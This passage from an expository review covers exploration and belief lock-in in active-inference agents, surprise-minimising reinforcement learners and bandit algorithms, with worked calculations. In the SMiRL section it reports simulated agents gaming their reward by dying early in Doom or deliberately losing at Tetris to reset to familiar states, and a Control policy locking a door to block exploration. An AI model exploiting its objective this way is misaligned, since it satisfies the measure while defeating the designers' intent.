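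Tschantz and colleagues set the balance between the two aims partly by hand. In their simulation, they gave the preference part of the score a weight of one tenth to keep it in the same range as the information part. They note that weaker preferences would have had the same effect. Even with this weight, the lamp agent would have scored A at 0.05 and B at 0.07 and stayed where it was.

The random agents' success also complicates the case for curiosity. In the main experiment, their models were as accurate as those of the information-seeking agents, probably because two actions and two sensory states leave little to explore. In a supplementary experiment with many more states, the information-seeking agents did learn considerably more accurate models. Tschantz and colleagues argue that epsilon-greedy exploration, in which an agent acts at random on a small share of steps, is unlikely to work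 well in complex environments. But they did not test such an agent, so although the experiment shows that goal-directed learning needs some exploration, it leaves open whether occasional random steps would provide enough.

### Exploring first and committing later

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, add a third kind of information gain, about which of several models of the world is correct. Their simulated agent plays a game with three coloured balls, of which it can see only one at a time. It has to name a colour, and learns whether it was right. The correct answer is green if the centre ball is green, the colour of the left ball if the centre ball is red, and the colour of the right ball if the centre ball is blue. The agent doesn't know this rule but has a list of 81 candidates that includes it.

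The agent looks at the balls and tries the answers that best separate the remaining candidate rules. When the odds in favour of one rule pass about nine million to one, it adopts that rule and drops the others. In the paper's detailed example, this happened on the eighteenth trial. Until then the agent had answered whether or not it expected to be right. From then on it gave only correct answers, avoiding the "incorrect" outcome that its preferences made highly surprising.

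Information seeking clearly helped. Over 64 games, agents with all three kinds of information gain found the rule after an average of 19.4 trials, compared with 28.5 for agents that sought information only about the colours of the balls. Without any information gain, the agents behaved at random, and about half had not found the rule after 64 trials. Random behaviour did much worse here than in the bacterium experiment, probably because a useful test in this game requires the agent to look at the right balls before it answers.

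However, Friston and colleagues gave the agent no preference between outcomes until it had adopted a rule, so no preferences competed with curiosity during the search. Under the preferences it then acquired, a correct answer has 0.2 bits of surprise, no answer has 3.1 and an incorrect answer has 11.7. If these preferences had applied from the start, a guess with one chance in three of being right would have had an expected surprise of 7.9 bits. A reply of "correct" or "incorrect" can carry at most 1 bit of information, so the agent would have had a strong reason not to guess, and without guessing it could not have learned the rule. Because the agent actually started with no preferences, it resembled the lamp agent without preferences, which visits B.

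An agent that is curious while it searches for a rule can still settle on a wrong one. In one of the 64 games, the agent did so on the sixth trial, and Friston and colleagues acknowledge that even a strict threshold leaves some risk of jumping to conclusions. A wrong rule in this game would keep producing incorrect answers, but the agent could have difficulty responding to that evidence. To stop an agent from seeking further novelty after it has chosen a rule, the paper suggests multiplying the stored evidence for that rule by a large number, such as 512. The agent would then need hundreds of contrary results in the same situation before it gave up a false prediction.

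### How preferences narrow what an agent learns

An agent's preferences can limit its learning even when they guide it towards the goal. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) trained agents to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one. The agents had the same information terms in their scores but different preferences. Some preferred only the final square, either strongly or weakly, while others also had an intermediate goal for each step.

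With strong preferences and intermediate goals, all ten agents of that type reached the far corner in every attempt from the eighth onwards. They settled on one route and learned less about the rest of the grid. Agents without intermediate goals made more mistakes but eventually discovered all six shortest routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a route, but did not test this. The agents with one route had a route that worked, but they also had many more untested beliefs, some of which could have mattered if the grid had changed.

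### How much curiosity is enough

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, offer what they describe as the first theoretical guarantee for agents that minimise expected free energy. Their agents multiply information gain by a curiosity coefficient, β, and subtract the expected cost of the outcome. Li and colleagues prove that such an agent will learn the truth if β is large enough, under certain conditions. At every step there has to be at least one available action for which

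β × information gain ≥ expected cost

The lamp agent gets no information in A, so if the cost is surprise measured against the preference for light, only B can meet this condition. The expected cost in B is 1.58 bits and the information gain is 0.09, so β has to be at least 17. But the agent would already choose B once β passed 12, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may be stricter than necessary.

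The more wrong an agent is, the more curiosity it needs to visit B. If the lamp agent gave "always on" a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, β would have to be about 173. If it gave "always on" a probability of zero, it would expect to learn nothing from B, and no value of β would be enough. A designer who doesn't know how mistaken an agent is therefore can't choose a value of β that is certain to work.

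The proof rests on the fact that an agent can't expect to gain more information in total than the uncertainty it started with, H₀. With enough curiosity, the expected cost of each chosen action is at most β times the information it brings, so the total expected cost that the agent can attribute to its false beliefs is at most β × H₀. The proof then assumes that false hypotheses, on average, make the chosen action look costlier than it really is, by at least an amount A. This limits how long the agent can go on giving those hypotheses much weight. To bring their total probability down to ε, it is enough to run for

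T ≥ β × H₀ / (A × ε)

steps, where β is the largest value used and A the smallest. More curiosity than necessary therefore weakens the guarantee, because the number of steps grows with β.

The theorem is slightly stronger than its proof supports. According to the theorem, the expected weight on false hypotheses will be small at step T, but the proof limits only the average over all steps up to T. This shows that the expected weight is small at some step, not that it stays small. The theorem also assumes that the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers, and Li and colleagues warn that their guarantees can weaken if the agent's model has the wrong form, if the world changes, or if the agent can observe only part of it. These conditions are common outside simulations.

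The required β also changes as the agent learns. For the lamp agent in B, it falls below 2 after six visits. It then rises, because the agent runs out of things to learn while even a lit lamp still carries a small penalty, and after thirteen visits it is higher than at the start. This doesn't harm the lamp agent, which by then prefers B anyway, but it means that an agent with a fixed β can learn successfully and still fail to meet the theorem's conditions.

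A second theorem concerns regret, the total loss from choosing worse actions than the best one available. Regret is at most the sum of the loss from curiosity, which grows with β, the loss from uncertainty about the task, and the accumulated error in the agent's own estimate of what is good. If that estimate stays wrong by a constant amount, the limit keeps rising at a steady rate, and the agent can keep choosing worse actions indefinitely.

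The experiments in the paper broadly agree with the theory. In a small test with a fixed list of hypotheses, agents with too little curiosity failed to settle on the truth. In a simulated search for the source of a chemical plume, and in related tasks, agents needed a larger β when their sensors revealed less about the unknown quantity, but too large a value made the estimates worse. Li and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate β, raising it only if the expected information stays small, and lowering it when more curiosity stops reducing the error. A designer can do this in a test where the error is visible, but an agent in lock-in can't because it can't measure its own error.

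*Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026), which sets out the method that Li and colleagues analyse, proposes a schedule that adjusts β automatically. One part estimates how large β has to be for information to compete with the agent's goals, and raises β when useful information is scarce. This would help the lamp agent, because B offers so little information relative to its drawbacks. Another part reduces curiosity as the agent's beliefs approach the level of certainty that the designer asked for. If the agent judges this by its own confidence, the schedule would reduce curiosity whether a belief had become certain through evidence or had been certain and wrong from the start.

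## Reinforcement learners rewarded for familiar states, and the two-player remedy

The lamp agent and the simulated bacterium both start with beliefs or preferences that a designer gave them. *SMiRL*, by Glen Berseth and colleagues, describes a reinforcement learner with no built-in preferences. It is rewarded only for reaching states that resemble those it has already visited. It can learn to play Tetris from this reward alone, but in a quiet maze an agent with the same reward learns to stand still.

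### Rewarding what is familiar

During an episode, which is a single run of a game or task, the agent repeats three steps:

1. It fits a probability distribution to the states it has seen so far in the episode.
2. It acts, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability that this distribution gave to the new state.
3. It adds the new state to its record and fits the distribution again.

At the end of the episode, the agent clears the record but keeps its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Because surprise is the negative logarithm of a probability, the policy that collects the most reward has the least total surprise.

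The distributions can be very simple. In Tetris, the agent tracks how often a block has occupied each of the board's 40 squares and adds up the surprise of all the squares. A square that is usually full adds little surprise when full and much more when empty.

The reward for a given board therefore changes during an episode. A tidy board might be surprising at step 10 and familiar by step 400. A policy that saw only the board could not tell these situations apart, so it would struggle to learn that tidying up now makes tidy boards less surprising later. Berseth and colleagues solve this by also giving the policy the current distribution and the number of steps so far. The reward is then a fixed function of the policy's inputs, as standard learning algorithms require.

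But an agent rewarded for familiar states can stay in a less predictable place because it has been there more often. Suppose such an agent lives in the two rooms with lamps. It counts four states, one for each combination of room and lamp, and starts as if it had seen each of them once. After ten steps in A, with the lamp on for nine of them, another step in A carries 0.72 bits of surprise on average. The first step in B carries 3.81 bits, even though the lamp there is always on, because the agent hasn't been in B during this episode. It would have to stay in B for about 100 steps before its total surprise fell below what it would have been in A. At the start of the episode, when neither room was familiar, going to B would have been no more surprising than going to A.

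### Tetris, Doom and falling robots

Berseth and colleagues tested the method in worlds that change even when the agent does nothing. In their version of Tetris, three-square pieces keep falling onto a board four squares wide and ten high. Nearly empty boards look more alike than full ones, so the agent can lower its surprise by clearing rows. After 3,000 rounds of training it played almost perfectly and no longer lost, matching an agent rewarded for not losing. The estimated entropy of its boards was less than a third of that under random play.

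In two scenarios of the video game Doom, the agent learned to dodge fireballs. The simulated robot, a humanoid, had three tasks. It slid towards a cliff at one metre per second, stood on a treadmill moving backwards at the same speed, or balanced on a pedestal while objects hit it. It learned to brace itself at the edge of the cliff, and it fell less often in all three tasks. These results are averages over six training runs for the games and twelve for the robot. Two novelty-seeking methods got worse at the games as training went on. In Tetris they built new patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and in the robot tasks they jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, because there are many different ways to fall.

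The surprise-minimising agents also found that they could keep things familiar more easily by ending the episode. In Doom, they learned to die as soon as possible and return to a starting position they knew, so Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent quickly stacked its pieces in a single tower and lost, so they let the episode continue after a loss and kept the old boards in the agent's record. The useful behaviour therefore depended on the designers preventing the agents from ending episodes early, as well as on the world being disruptive.

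The paper measures how disruptive a world is by comparing the entropy of the states that three policies visit: a random one, a surprise minimiser and a novelty seeker. In a disruptive world, random behaviour produces about as much variety as novelty seeking, but a surprise minimiser can greatly reduce that variety. In a calm world, there is little variety for it to reduce. On the paper's scale, where negative numbers mean more disruption, Tetris scores −10.4 and one of the Doom scenarios −43.4, while the Atari game Berzerk scores 14.3. Berseth and colleagues therefore expected their method to do poorly in most Atari games.

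### When nothing happens

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent the same reward in a maze where nothing else moves. It learned to stand in one place, because no other behaviour in the maze would have earned more reward. Although this looks like lock-in, the agent was not short of evidence. Its actions were all random at the start of training, and the random share fell to 1% only over the first million of its ten million steps. Since the agent wasn't mistaken about anything, more exploration would not have changed its behaviour.

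A different test in *SMiRL* does involve an untested belief. Enemies chase the agent through a building with a safe room on the far side, and the doors on the way change position in each episode. Searching for the doors means more surprise at first but much less later. With only the reward for familiar states, the agent didn't explore enough to find the safe room, so it never learned that there was a calmer place. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting locations it had rarely been to, the agent learned to search for the doors.

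A novelty bonus also helped the robot stay on the treadmill longer. It made no difference on the cliff or the pedestal, where the robot already did well.

Rewards for novelty and familiarity can work together because the novelty bonus compares a state with everything the agent has met in training, while surprise is measured only within the current episode. After enough episodes, the safe room is no longer novel, but it is still calm in every episode.

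### When the surprise never ends

Agents that seek novelty can also get stuck. In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a curious agent whose reward is the error in its own predictions. As the agent learns to predict something, the error shrinks and it moves on. But it can never learn to predict the next image on a television showing static, so its reward doesn't fall and it keeps watching. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. If the lamp in B really did flicker, an agent that maximised surprise would stay there forever, getting one bit of surprise at each step but learning nothing more once it knew the lamp was fair.

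In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) calculate that an agent that maximises the entropy of its observations spends time in each state in proportion to 2^h, where h is the entropy, in bits, of the observations in that state. It would therefore spend 1,024 times as long in front of a screen with ten bits of noise as in front of a blank one.

Schmidhuber's second proposal was to reward the fall in error after each learning step. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, develop this idea. They point out that an agent rewarded for raw error explores noisy worlds no better than a random one. Their agent's reward is

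current prediction error − estimated error after learning is complete

where a second network learns to make the estimate. For a fair flicker the two errors become equal and the reward disappears. This makes the reward close to information gain. In a small grid world with both learnable and random cells, the method produced more accurate predictions than rewards for raw error or for rarely visited states.

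*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes the same general shift in the field, from rewarding surprise to rewarding progress in understanding. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), whose method also rewards improvement in the agent's model, still calls reliable exploration around sources of noise an open problem.

### Two policies in one body

Fickinger and colleagues try to avoid both traps by having two policies, Explore and Control, take turns controlling the same agent. Each acts for a fixed number of steps at a time until the episode ends. As in SMiRL, a probability distribution tracks what the agent has observed during the episode.

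Control's reward at each step is the log probability of its observation, so it earns more by making its surroundings familiar. Explore's reward is the negative of Control's total reward on Control's next turn. Explore therefore gets no reward for surprise during its own turn. It benefits only by leaving the agent in a situation that is hard for Control to escape or make familiar.

In practice, only the second half of Control's turn counts towards the rewards. This gives Control time to take actions that are surprising at first but reduce surprise later. If Explore leaves the agent in front of a noisy screen near an exit, Control can move it out before the scoring starts. If Control keeps the agent in a dark room, Explore can take it out again on its next turn.

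### What the coverage theorem guarantees

Fickinger and colleagues prove that the game makes the agent cover its world, in a limited sense. They assume that each observation reveals which state the agent is in, however noisy the observation is. The entropy of the observations then has two parts:

H(observations) = average noise within states + H(states)

The second part measures how widely the agent spreads itself over the states. They define a dark room as any state with the lowest possible noise. They assume that from every state the agent can be sure of reaching some dark room in exactly T steps, the length of Control's turn, and can get back just as quickly.

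If Control plays perfectly, it always ends its turn in a dark room. These rooms are all equally noisy, so Explore can gain only by making the agent spread out more. If some place were more than T steps from every dark room that Control uses, Explore could leave the agent there. Control would then have to finish in a dark room it hadn't used before, which would increase the spread. Under perfect play, therefore, every state is within T steps of one that the agent visits.

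This does not mean that the agent visits every state. If two rooms were one step apart, an agent that always stayed in one of them would satisfy the theorem. The proof also assumes that Explore can start Control's turn from any state, although a real Explore policy can only reach states within its allotted steps. Most importantly for lock-in, the theorem describes what happens once both policies have found their best play. In the lamp example, Control would need to know that B is the calmer room, which the lamp agent gets wrong.

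### What happened when they played

The main experiment used a grid of four rooms, some dark and some with lights that changed colour at random. The two-policy agent visited all four rooms during training, and more rooms per episode than the other methods. The surprise minimiser stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall. The lights distracted the agent trained with random network distillation (RND), a common method that rewards unfamiliar observations.

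In a Doom scenario, only the two-policy agent covered every position along the horizontal axis in the first 1,000 training steps. Fickinger and colleagues also trained agents on four Atari games without showing them the score. The two-policy agent played best in three of the games, and SMiRL played best in the fourth, Freeway.

The comparisons may overstate how well the methods perform. For each one, Fickinger and colleagues did six training runs and plotted the best three to measure best-case performance, so the plots show little about how often the two-player game works. The Freeway result also conflicts with later evidence, in which a surprise-minimising agent trained by Hugessen and colleagues scored zero on Freeway. The two groups used different learning algorithms and processed the images differently, so the method seems sensitive to such details.

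In one experiment that bears directly on lock-in, the agent started in a noisy room with an open door to a dark one. Control acted for the first 32 steps, Explore for the next 32 and Control for the last 32. Control first learned to go to the dark room. Explore then learned to return to the noisy room and move as far from the door as possible, so that Control would not have time to get back before the scoring began. In response, Control learned to use its first turn to lock the door with the agent inside the dark room.

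Control learned to stop the agent from exploring. Fickinger and colleagues rightly present this as a sign that the game produces increasingly complex skills. But nothing in the rewards prevents Control from blocking exploration, and a locked door can violate the theorem's assumption that the agent can always get back out in time.

In another room, the agent could flip a switch to stop the lights from flashing. The two-policy agent and SMiRL used it about equally often, while RND never learned to. When the researchers cleared the two-policy agent's record after every round instead of every episode, it used the switch more than SMiRL did. They think it did so because it no longer had familiar states to return to and had to reduce the noise around it instead.

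### Choosing a direction by feedback

Hugessen and colleagues object that an adversarial game like this is prone to unstable training. The concern is reasonable, because each policy has to learn while its opponent is also changing, but they raise it in one sentence and don't test their method against the game. Plotting only the best three runs is consistent with unstable training but doesn't establish it.

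Their alternative is a single agent that either minimises or maximises surprise for a whole episode. A bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which of several options pays best, makes the choice. After each episode, it receives the feedback

|H(episode) − H(random)| / H(random)

which compares the entropy of the states in that episode with the entropy under random behaviour. Suppose random behaviour gives an entropy of 10. An episode that brings it down to 4 scores 0.6, and one that raises it to 13 scores 0.3, so the bandit comes to favour minimising. The idea is that an agent that changes the entropy a lot, in either direction, must have some control over its world. The algorithm also gives a bonus to whichever option it has tried less, so it keeps checking both.

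The agent learned to maximise surprise in the maze, where it found the exit, and to minimise it in Tetris. In another test, it moved around a field of randomly flying butterflies, and catching them made the field more predictable. On a large field, the agent chose to minimise surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies.

On a small field, the agent chose to maximise surprise and avoided the butterflies. Random movement already catches most of the butterflies on a small field, so catching them does not distinguish an agent from a random one. The feedback measures how far the agent departs from chance, which is not always a sign of useful behaviour. In two of five simplified Atari games, the agent did about as well as one trained on the score, but in the other three the score had little to do with entropy.

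### One reward for both directions

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, criticise methods that switch between the two aims, because each switch changes what the agent is trying to learn. Hugessen and colleagues had partly anticipated this by giving their policy the bandit's choice as an input. Furutanpey and Dustdar instead propose one reward for all situations, which they derive from the novelty term in expected free energy:

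information gain − λ × unavoidable surprise

Here the information gain is about how the world works, and λ sets how strongly the agent is penalised for noise. The agent explores while there is something to learn. After that, only the second term is left, and the agent avoids noise.

PRIME was tested on a small butterfly field and a small maze, with fifteen runs per method. One rival method, Disagreement, trains several models and rewards the agent for going where their predictions differ.

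| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task itself | 4.11 | 0.93 |

PRIME did reasonably well at both tasks, but so did RND, which has only one aim. Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest that RND succeeded because the noise in these tests was about equally strong everywhere, so no place was especially distracting. They leave a comparison with the switching methods for later work. PRIME's success rate in the maze fell from a peak of 0.79 to 0.04 by the end of training. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected this, since an agent with no preferences has no reason to go to the exit after it has learned the maze.

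As defined, this reward would not free the lamp agent. The information gain in B is 0.09 bits and the unavoidable surprise the agent expects there is 0.90, compared with 0 and 0.47 in A, so the agent would visit B only if λ were below about 0.2. The working version of PRIME may do better, because it replaces information gain with a bonus that depends on how often the agent has been in similar situations. Apart from a scaling factor, the bonus starts at 0.58 and falls to 0.09 after nine visits. It doesn't depend on what the agent believes it will find, so even an agent certain that the lamp in B flickers would get the full bonus for going there.

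### More places or better beliefs

The game between Explore and Control shares this advantage, because Explore can try B without expecting any information from it. If Explore leaves the agent at B, Control spends its turn observing a lamp that never goes off, and it can learn that B is a good place to stay. In this example, the game would correct a mistake that curiosity might not correct.

However, Fickinger and colleagues measured the rooms their agent visited, the skills it learned and its scores, not whether its beliefs became more accurate. Their probability distribution could not have shown this, because it describes how often the agent has seen each observation, not what its actions lead to, and it starts afresh in every episode. Any lasting mistake would be in the policies, as a habit of avoiding actions that would in fact increase reward.

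Explore also looks for situations that Control handles badly, which are not necessarily the ones Control has false beliefs about. Suppose Control has never pulled a lever because it expects a brief flash of light, but the lever does nothing. Explore gains nothing by pulling it, so the game gives neither policy a lasting reason to learn what the lever does.

An agent can also visit more states without learning more. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an RND agent with a goal-directed one in a building with a noisy TV in one room. The RND agent covered 91% of the 371 possible states and the goal-directed agent 36%, but many of the extra states differed only in what the TV was showing. The RND agent spent two to four times as long in that room, even after it had found the goal, and the noise reduced its success rate by about 11%,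 compared with 8% for the other agent.

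## A learner with two options: when random trials are enough

Calculating how likely an agent is to lock into a fixed belief takes a few lines of algebra when it has only two options, but is hard in a maze or a video game. Researchers call the two-option setting a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine.

Suppose a learner picks one of two options each round and receives either 1 or nothing. It knows that option 1 pays half the time. Option 2 pays 60% of the time, but the learner starts with a uniform prior, which treats every payoff rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After w wins in n trials of option 2, it estimates this rate as (w + 1)/(n + 2). The learner is greedy, meaning it always picks the option with the higher estimated rate. If the two are equal, it picks option 2.

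The estimates start out equal at 1/2, so the learner tries option 2. It keeps choosing option 2 as long as that option has won at least as often as it has lost. Once losses outnumber wins by one, the learner goes back to option 1. It learns nothing about option 2 there, so it never tries option 2 again.

The number of wins minus losses is a random walk that starts at 0 and goes up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4. Let q be the probability that it ever reaches −1. It may get there on the first trial, with probability 0.4. Otherwise it is at +1 and has to come down two steps, each of which has probability q of ever happening. So

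q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. This walk drifts upwards, so it has some chance of never reaching −1, which rules out 1. The learner therefore has a 2/3 chance of abandoning the better option forever.

If the learner gives up on option 2, it usually does so early. It gives up after a single trial in 40% of all runs, and in the runs where it gives up, it takes five trials on average. If option 2 paid less than half the time, the walk would drift downwards and the learner would be certain to leave, so the opposite mistake can't last. The false belief isn't firm, since after one loss the learner still sees a one in four chance that option 2 is better.

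This learner maximises reward and ignores surprise. It gets stuck on option 1, the less predictable option, which carries 1 bit of surprise per round, while option 2 has an entropy of 0.97 bits. A learner that minimised expected surprise, with the same prior and the same rule for ties, would have stayed with option 2 and learned its payoff rate, because the entropy of a prediction about two outcomes never exceeds 1 bit. Lock-in can occur whenever an agent's beliefs determine which data it collects, and minimising surprise is one of several aims that can lead to it.

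### Planning ahead and still not learning

The greedy learner looks only one round ahead. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) studied a seller who plans over an unlimited future but values later profits less. The seller chooses from a finite set of prices without knowing how demand depends on price. Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the truth about demand. Economists call this incomplete learning, which means that, with some probability, an agent takes the best option only a finite number of times even if it keeps choosing forever.

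Suppose the two-option learner counts each round 10% less than the one before, and option 2 has lost its first two trials. The learner now estimates option 2's payoff rate at 1/4, so trying it again would lower the expected payoff in that round by 0.25. Even if that trial revealed option 2's exact payoff rate, the expected later benefit would be only 0.14, so the learner is right to stop. Option 2 is actually the better option, but it loses its first two trials 16% of the time, so the best plan abandons it at least that often.

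A patient learner is less likely to lock into a false belief, but it still can, and when it does, it has made no mistake by its own standards. A designer who wants it to find the truth anyway has to make it take actions that those standards don't justify.

### Random rules and their cost

Researchers judge such rules by their expected regret compared with always taking the better option. A learner stuck on option 1 adds 0.1 to its regret every round.

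The simplest random rule is epsilon-greedy, which chooses at random in a share ε of rounds and otherwise picks the option that looks best. If ε is 0.1 and the random choices are spread evenly over both options, a learner that has given up on option 2 still tries it in 5% of rounds. Once option 2's losses outnumber its wins by one, the learner needs five of these trials on average to bring them level, which takes about 100 rounds. The losses can move ahead again, and on average the learner spends about 200 rounds in total preferring the wrong option.

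Because this learner keeps trying both options indefinitely, it is certain to learn their true payoff rates eventually. After that it still takes option 1 in 5% of rounds, losing 0.1 each time. This averages 0.005 per round, a twentieth of the stuck learner's loss. Over 10,000 rounds its expected regret is about 68, compared with about 670 for the greedy learner, an average that includes runs where the greedy learner doesn't get stuck.

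With a fixed ε, regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Shrinking ε over time can slow this growth, but not if ε shrinks too fast. If ε is 1/t² in round t, the learner can expect less than one random trial of option 2 ever, so it can stay stuck. If ε is 1/t, the random trials never run out, but the learner can expect only about seven of option 2 in the first million rounds. If ε is c/t and c is large enough, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For these two options, c has to be roughly 100, which makes the first 100 rounds entirely random. The necessary value of c depends on the difference between the options, which the learner doesn't know.

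Softmax chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × estimate), so options that look worse get fewer trials. With β at 29.4, a learner that knows both payoff rates takes option 1 in 5% of rounds, as the epsilon-greedy learner does. But after a single loss on option 2, the softmax learner tries it again only about once in 136 rounds, compared with once in 20 under epsilon-greedy. This wastes fewer rounds if option 2 is bad, but delays learning if it only looks bad. With a fixed β the learner never stops trying either option, so it eventually learns the true payoff rates. Raising β over time reduces the number of rounds spent on the worse option, but raising it too quickly brings lock-in back.

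Under Thompson sampling, the learner draws one possible payoff rate for each option from its current beliefs and takes the option with the higher draw. It therefore chooses each option with the probability it assigns to that option being the best. After one loss on option 2, it tries that option again with probability 1/4. After 60 wins in 100 trials of option 2, it goes back to option 1 about 2% of the time. The learner explores less as evidence comes in, without the designer setting a schedule.

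Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, give the standard regret rate for Thompson sampling and for UCB1, a rule without randomness that adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate. Over T rounds, with a difference of Δ between the two options, the regret is at most a constant times

min(1/Δ, √T) × log T

No rule can do much better. The result assumes that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that their probabilities never change, and that a trial affects only the round in which it happens. Thompson sampling needs further conditions when actions have lasting effects. If an opponent sets the payoffs, a learner needs rules designed for the worst case.

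| Rule | Chance of trying option 2 after it loses its first trial | Long-run loss per round | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0.1 if stuck, otherwise 0 | Proportional to rounds |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 0.005 | Proportional to rounds |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = c/t | c/(2t), falling over time | Falls to 0 | Logarithmic if c is large enough |
| Softmax, β = 29.4 | 0.7% | 0.005 | Proportional to rounds |
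| Thompson sampling | 25% | Falls to 0 | Logarithmic |

### When randomness is too timid

Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues studied how often greedy choice fails in general. In their model, customers arrive one at a time, read every earlier review of two products, and buy the one that looks better. Each product starts with N₀ reviews. If all the early reviews of the better product happen to be bad, nobody will buy it, but this becomes extremely unlikely as N₀ grows.

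A milder run of bad luck is enough to stop anyone from ever buying the better product. This happens if its early average falls somewhat below the other product's true quality and the other product's average never drops to that level. When the two products are close in quality, this happens with probability at least a constant times 1/√N₀, so a hundred times as many early reviews would reduce this lower bound only tenfold.

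The theorem also covers customers who are optimistic, pessimistic or random, as long as the value they give a product stays within a confidence interval around its average rating. These include customers who use a limited form of Thompson sampling, in which a draw outside the interval moves to its nearest edge. The width of the interval depends on a fixed number η, and the probability of failure is at least e^(−O(η)), a bound that shrinks as η grows but never reaches zero.

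Acting at random is therefore not enough by itself. The learner must sometimes take an option whose whole confidence interval lies below its rival's. Epsilon-greedy does this because its random choices ignore the estimates. Full Thompson sampling and UCB1 avoid the problem by allowing for more uncertainty as the number of rounds grows. Banihashem and colleagues also show that the whole group achieves the best possible regret rate even if only a small constant share of customers are extremely optimistic.

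Another of their results holds without early reviews. Suppose customers share a prior that correctly describes how product quality varies, and they expect the second product to be worse than the first by 0.1. Then with probability at least 0.1, nobody ever tries it. The proof uses the fact that new evidence leaves a Bayesian estimate unchanged on average, so the expected difference must still average 0.1 after any number of purchases. Customers try the second product only once the expected difference has fallen to zero or below, so the cases where nobody tries it must account for the positive average. Since the difference can never exceed 1, those cases must have a total probability of at least 0.1.

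Even when customers shop more than once and can explore for their own benefit, the group can still fail. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) gave each agent a fixed number of decisions. Each agent plans its own decisions perfectly and sees everything that happened before. Whatever the number of decisions, the group fails with positive probability and its expected regret grows in proportion to time. The proof covers two options with Beta priors, the family that includes the uniform prior, and a small penalty for each trial. After enough bad luck, no single agent expects to gain enough from another trial to outweigh the penalty, and each newcomer sees the same discouraging record.

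### Decoys

Sometimes a greedy learner doesn't need to explore because one option provides information about another. If the learner knew that the two payoff rates added up to 1.1, it could work out from option 1's rate alone that option 2 pays off 60% of the time.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition for when this kind of knowledge is enough. It defines a decoy as a false hypothesis that makes a worse option look best but correctly predicts how well that option pays. For the two-option learner, "option 2 pays 40%" is a decoy. A learner that believes it will choose option 1, which pays exactly as the hypothesis predicts, so the learner will never see evidence against it. The lamp agent's belief that B flickers works the same way.

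Greedy learning succeeds with logarithmic regret if the learner's finite list of hypotheses includes the truth and contains no decoy. If the list does contain a decoy, a learner that starts with one trial of each option has a positive probability of following the decoy forever. That probability can be very small, and the paper's general lower bound on it shrinks rapidly as the hypotheses become harder to tell apart.

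Greedy learning can succeed when there are no decoys, but Slivkins and colleagues point out that almost any sensible algorithm then succeeds too, including one that keeps taking an option only while it might still be the best. They also find decoys in almost all cases of several standard problems, such as those where payoffs depend linearly on an option's features. Greedy learning does better when circumstances vary widely enough from round to round and payoffs follow a simple formula. The best-looking option then keeps changing, so the learner gets varied data without deliberately exploring.

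### Epsilon-greedy from minimising entropy

In *Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization*, Allahverdyan, Galstyan and colleagues (2018) derive epsilon-greedy, which can look like an arbitrary addition to a learner's aims, from a principle that sounds close to minimising surprise. Their agent decides in advance how much expected cost it will accept to explore, and it never gives a higher-cost action a higher probability than a lower-cost one. Among the probabilities that meet both conditions, it chooses those with the lowest entropy, which they interpret as aversion to risk.

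One solution gives the action with the lowest expected loss the highest probability and splits the rest equally among the others, as epsilon-greedy does. This is always at least a local minimum of the entropy, meaning that small changes to the probabilities can't lower it if the overall expected loss stays the same. Maximising the entropy at that same expected loss gives softmax. With only two actions, the overall expected loss determines the probabilities, so epsilon-greedy and softmax are the same.

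With three actions, minimising and maximising entropy give different results. If the actions have losses of 0, 0.1 and 1, and the agent accepts an average loss of 0.11, minimising entropy gives them probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, while maximising it gives about 51%, 42% and 7%. The entropy minimiser takes both the lowest-loss and the highest-loss action more often.

But lower entropy can also mean dropping an action. If the costs are 0, 0.9 and 1 and the budget is 0.1, the entropy minimiser takes the first action 89% of the time, the second 11% of the time and the third never. It then no longer tests its belief about the third action's cost. A larger exploration budget can also cause the agent to drop an action. With costs of 0, 0.33 and 1, the third action's probability falls from about 11% to zero when the budget passes 0.15. Allahverdyan and colleagues compare this to cognitive dissonance,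 in which people who have invested more in something consider fewer alternatives.

The exploration in this derivation comes from the budget. Without the budget, the agent could reduce the entropy to zero by always taking the action that looks best. This entropy is also that of the agent's own choices, whereas the lamp agent minimised the entropy of what it expected to see. The derivation therefore doesn't show that minimising surprise leads to exploration.

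### Worlds where exploration should not end

Shrinking ε makes sense for the two-option learner because it has only one payoff rate to discover. By contrast, *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) describes a world in which there is always more to learn and a large benefit from learning it. Its introductory example is a student who guesses the digits of π, where a longer guess brings a larger reward if correct and a larger penalty if incorrect.

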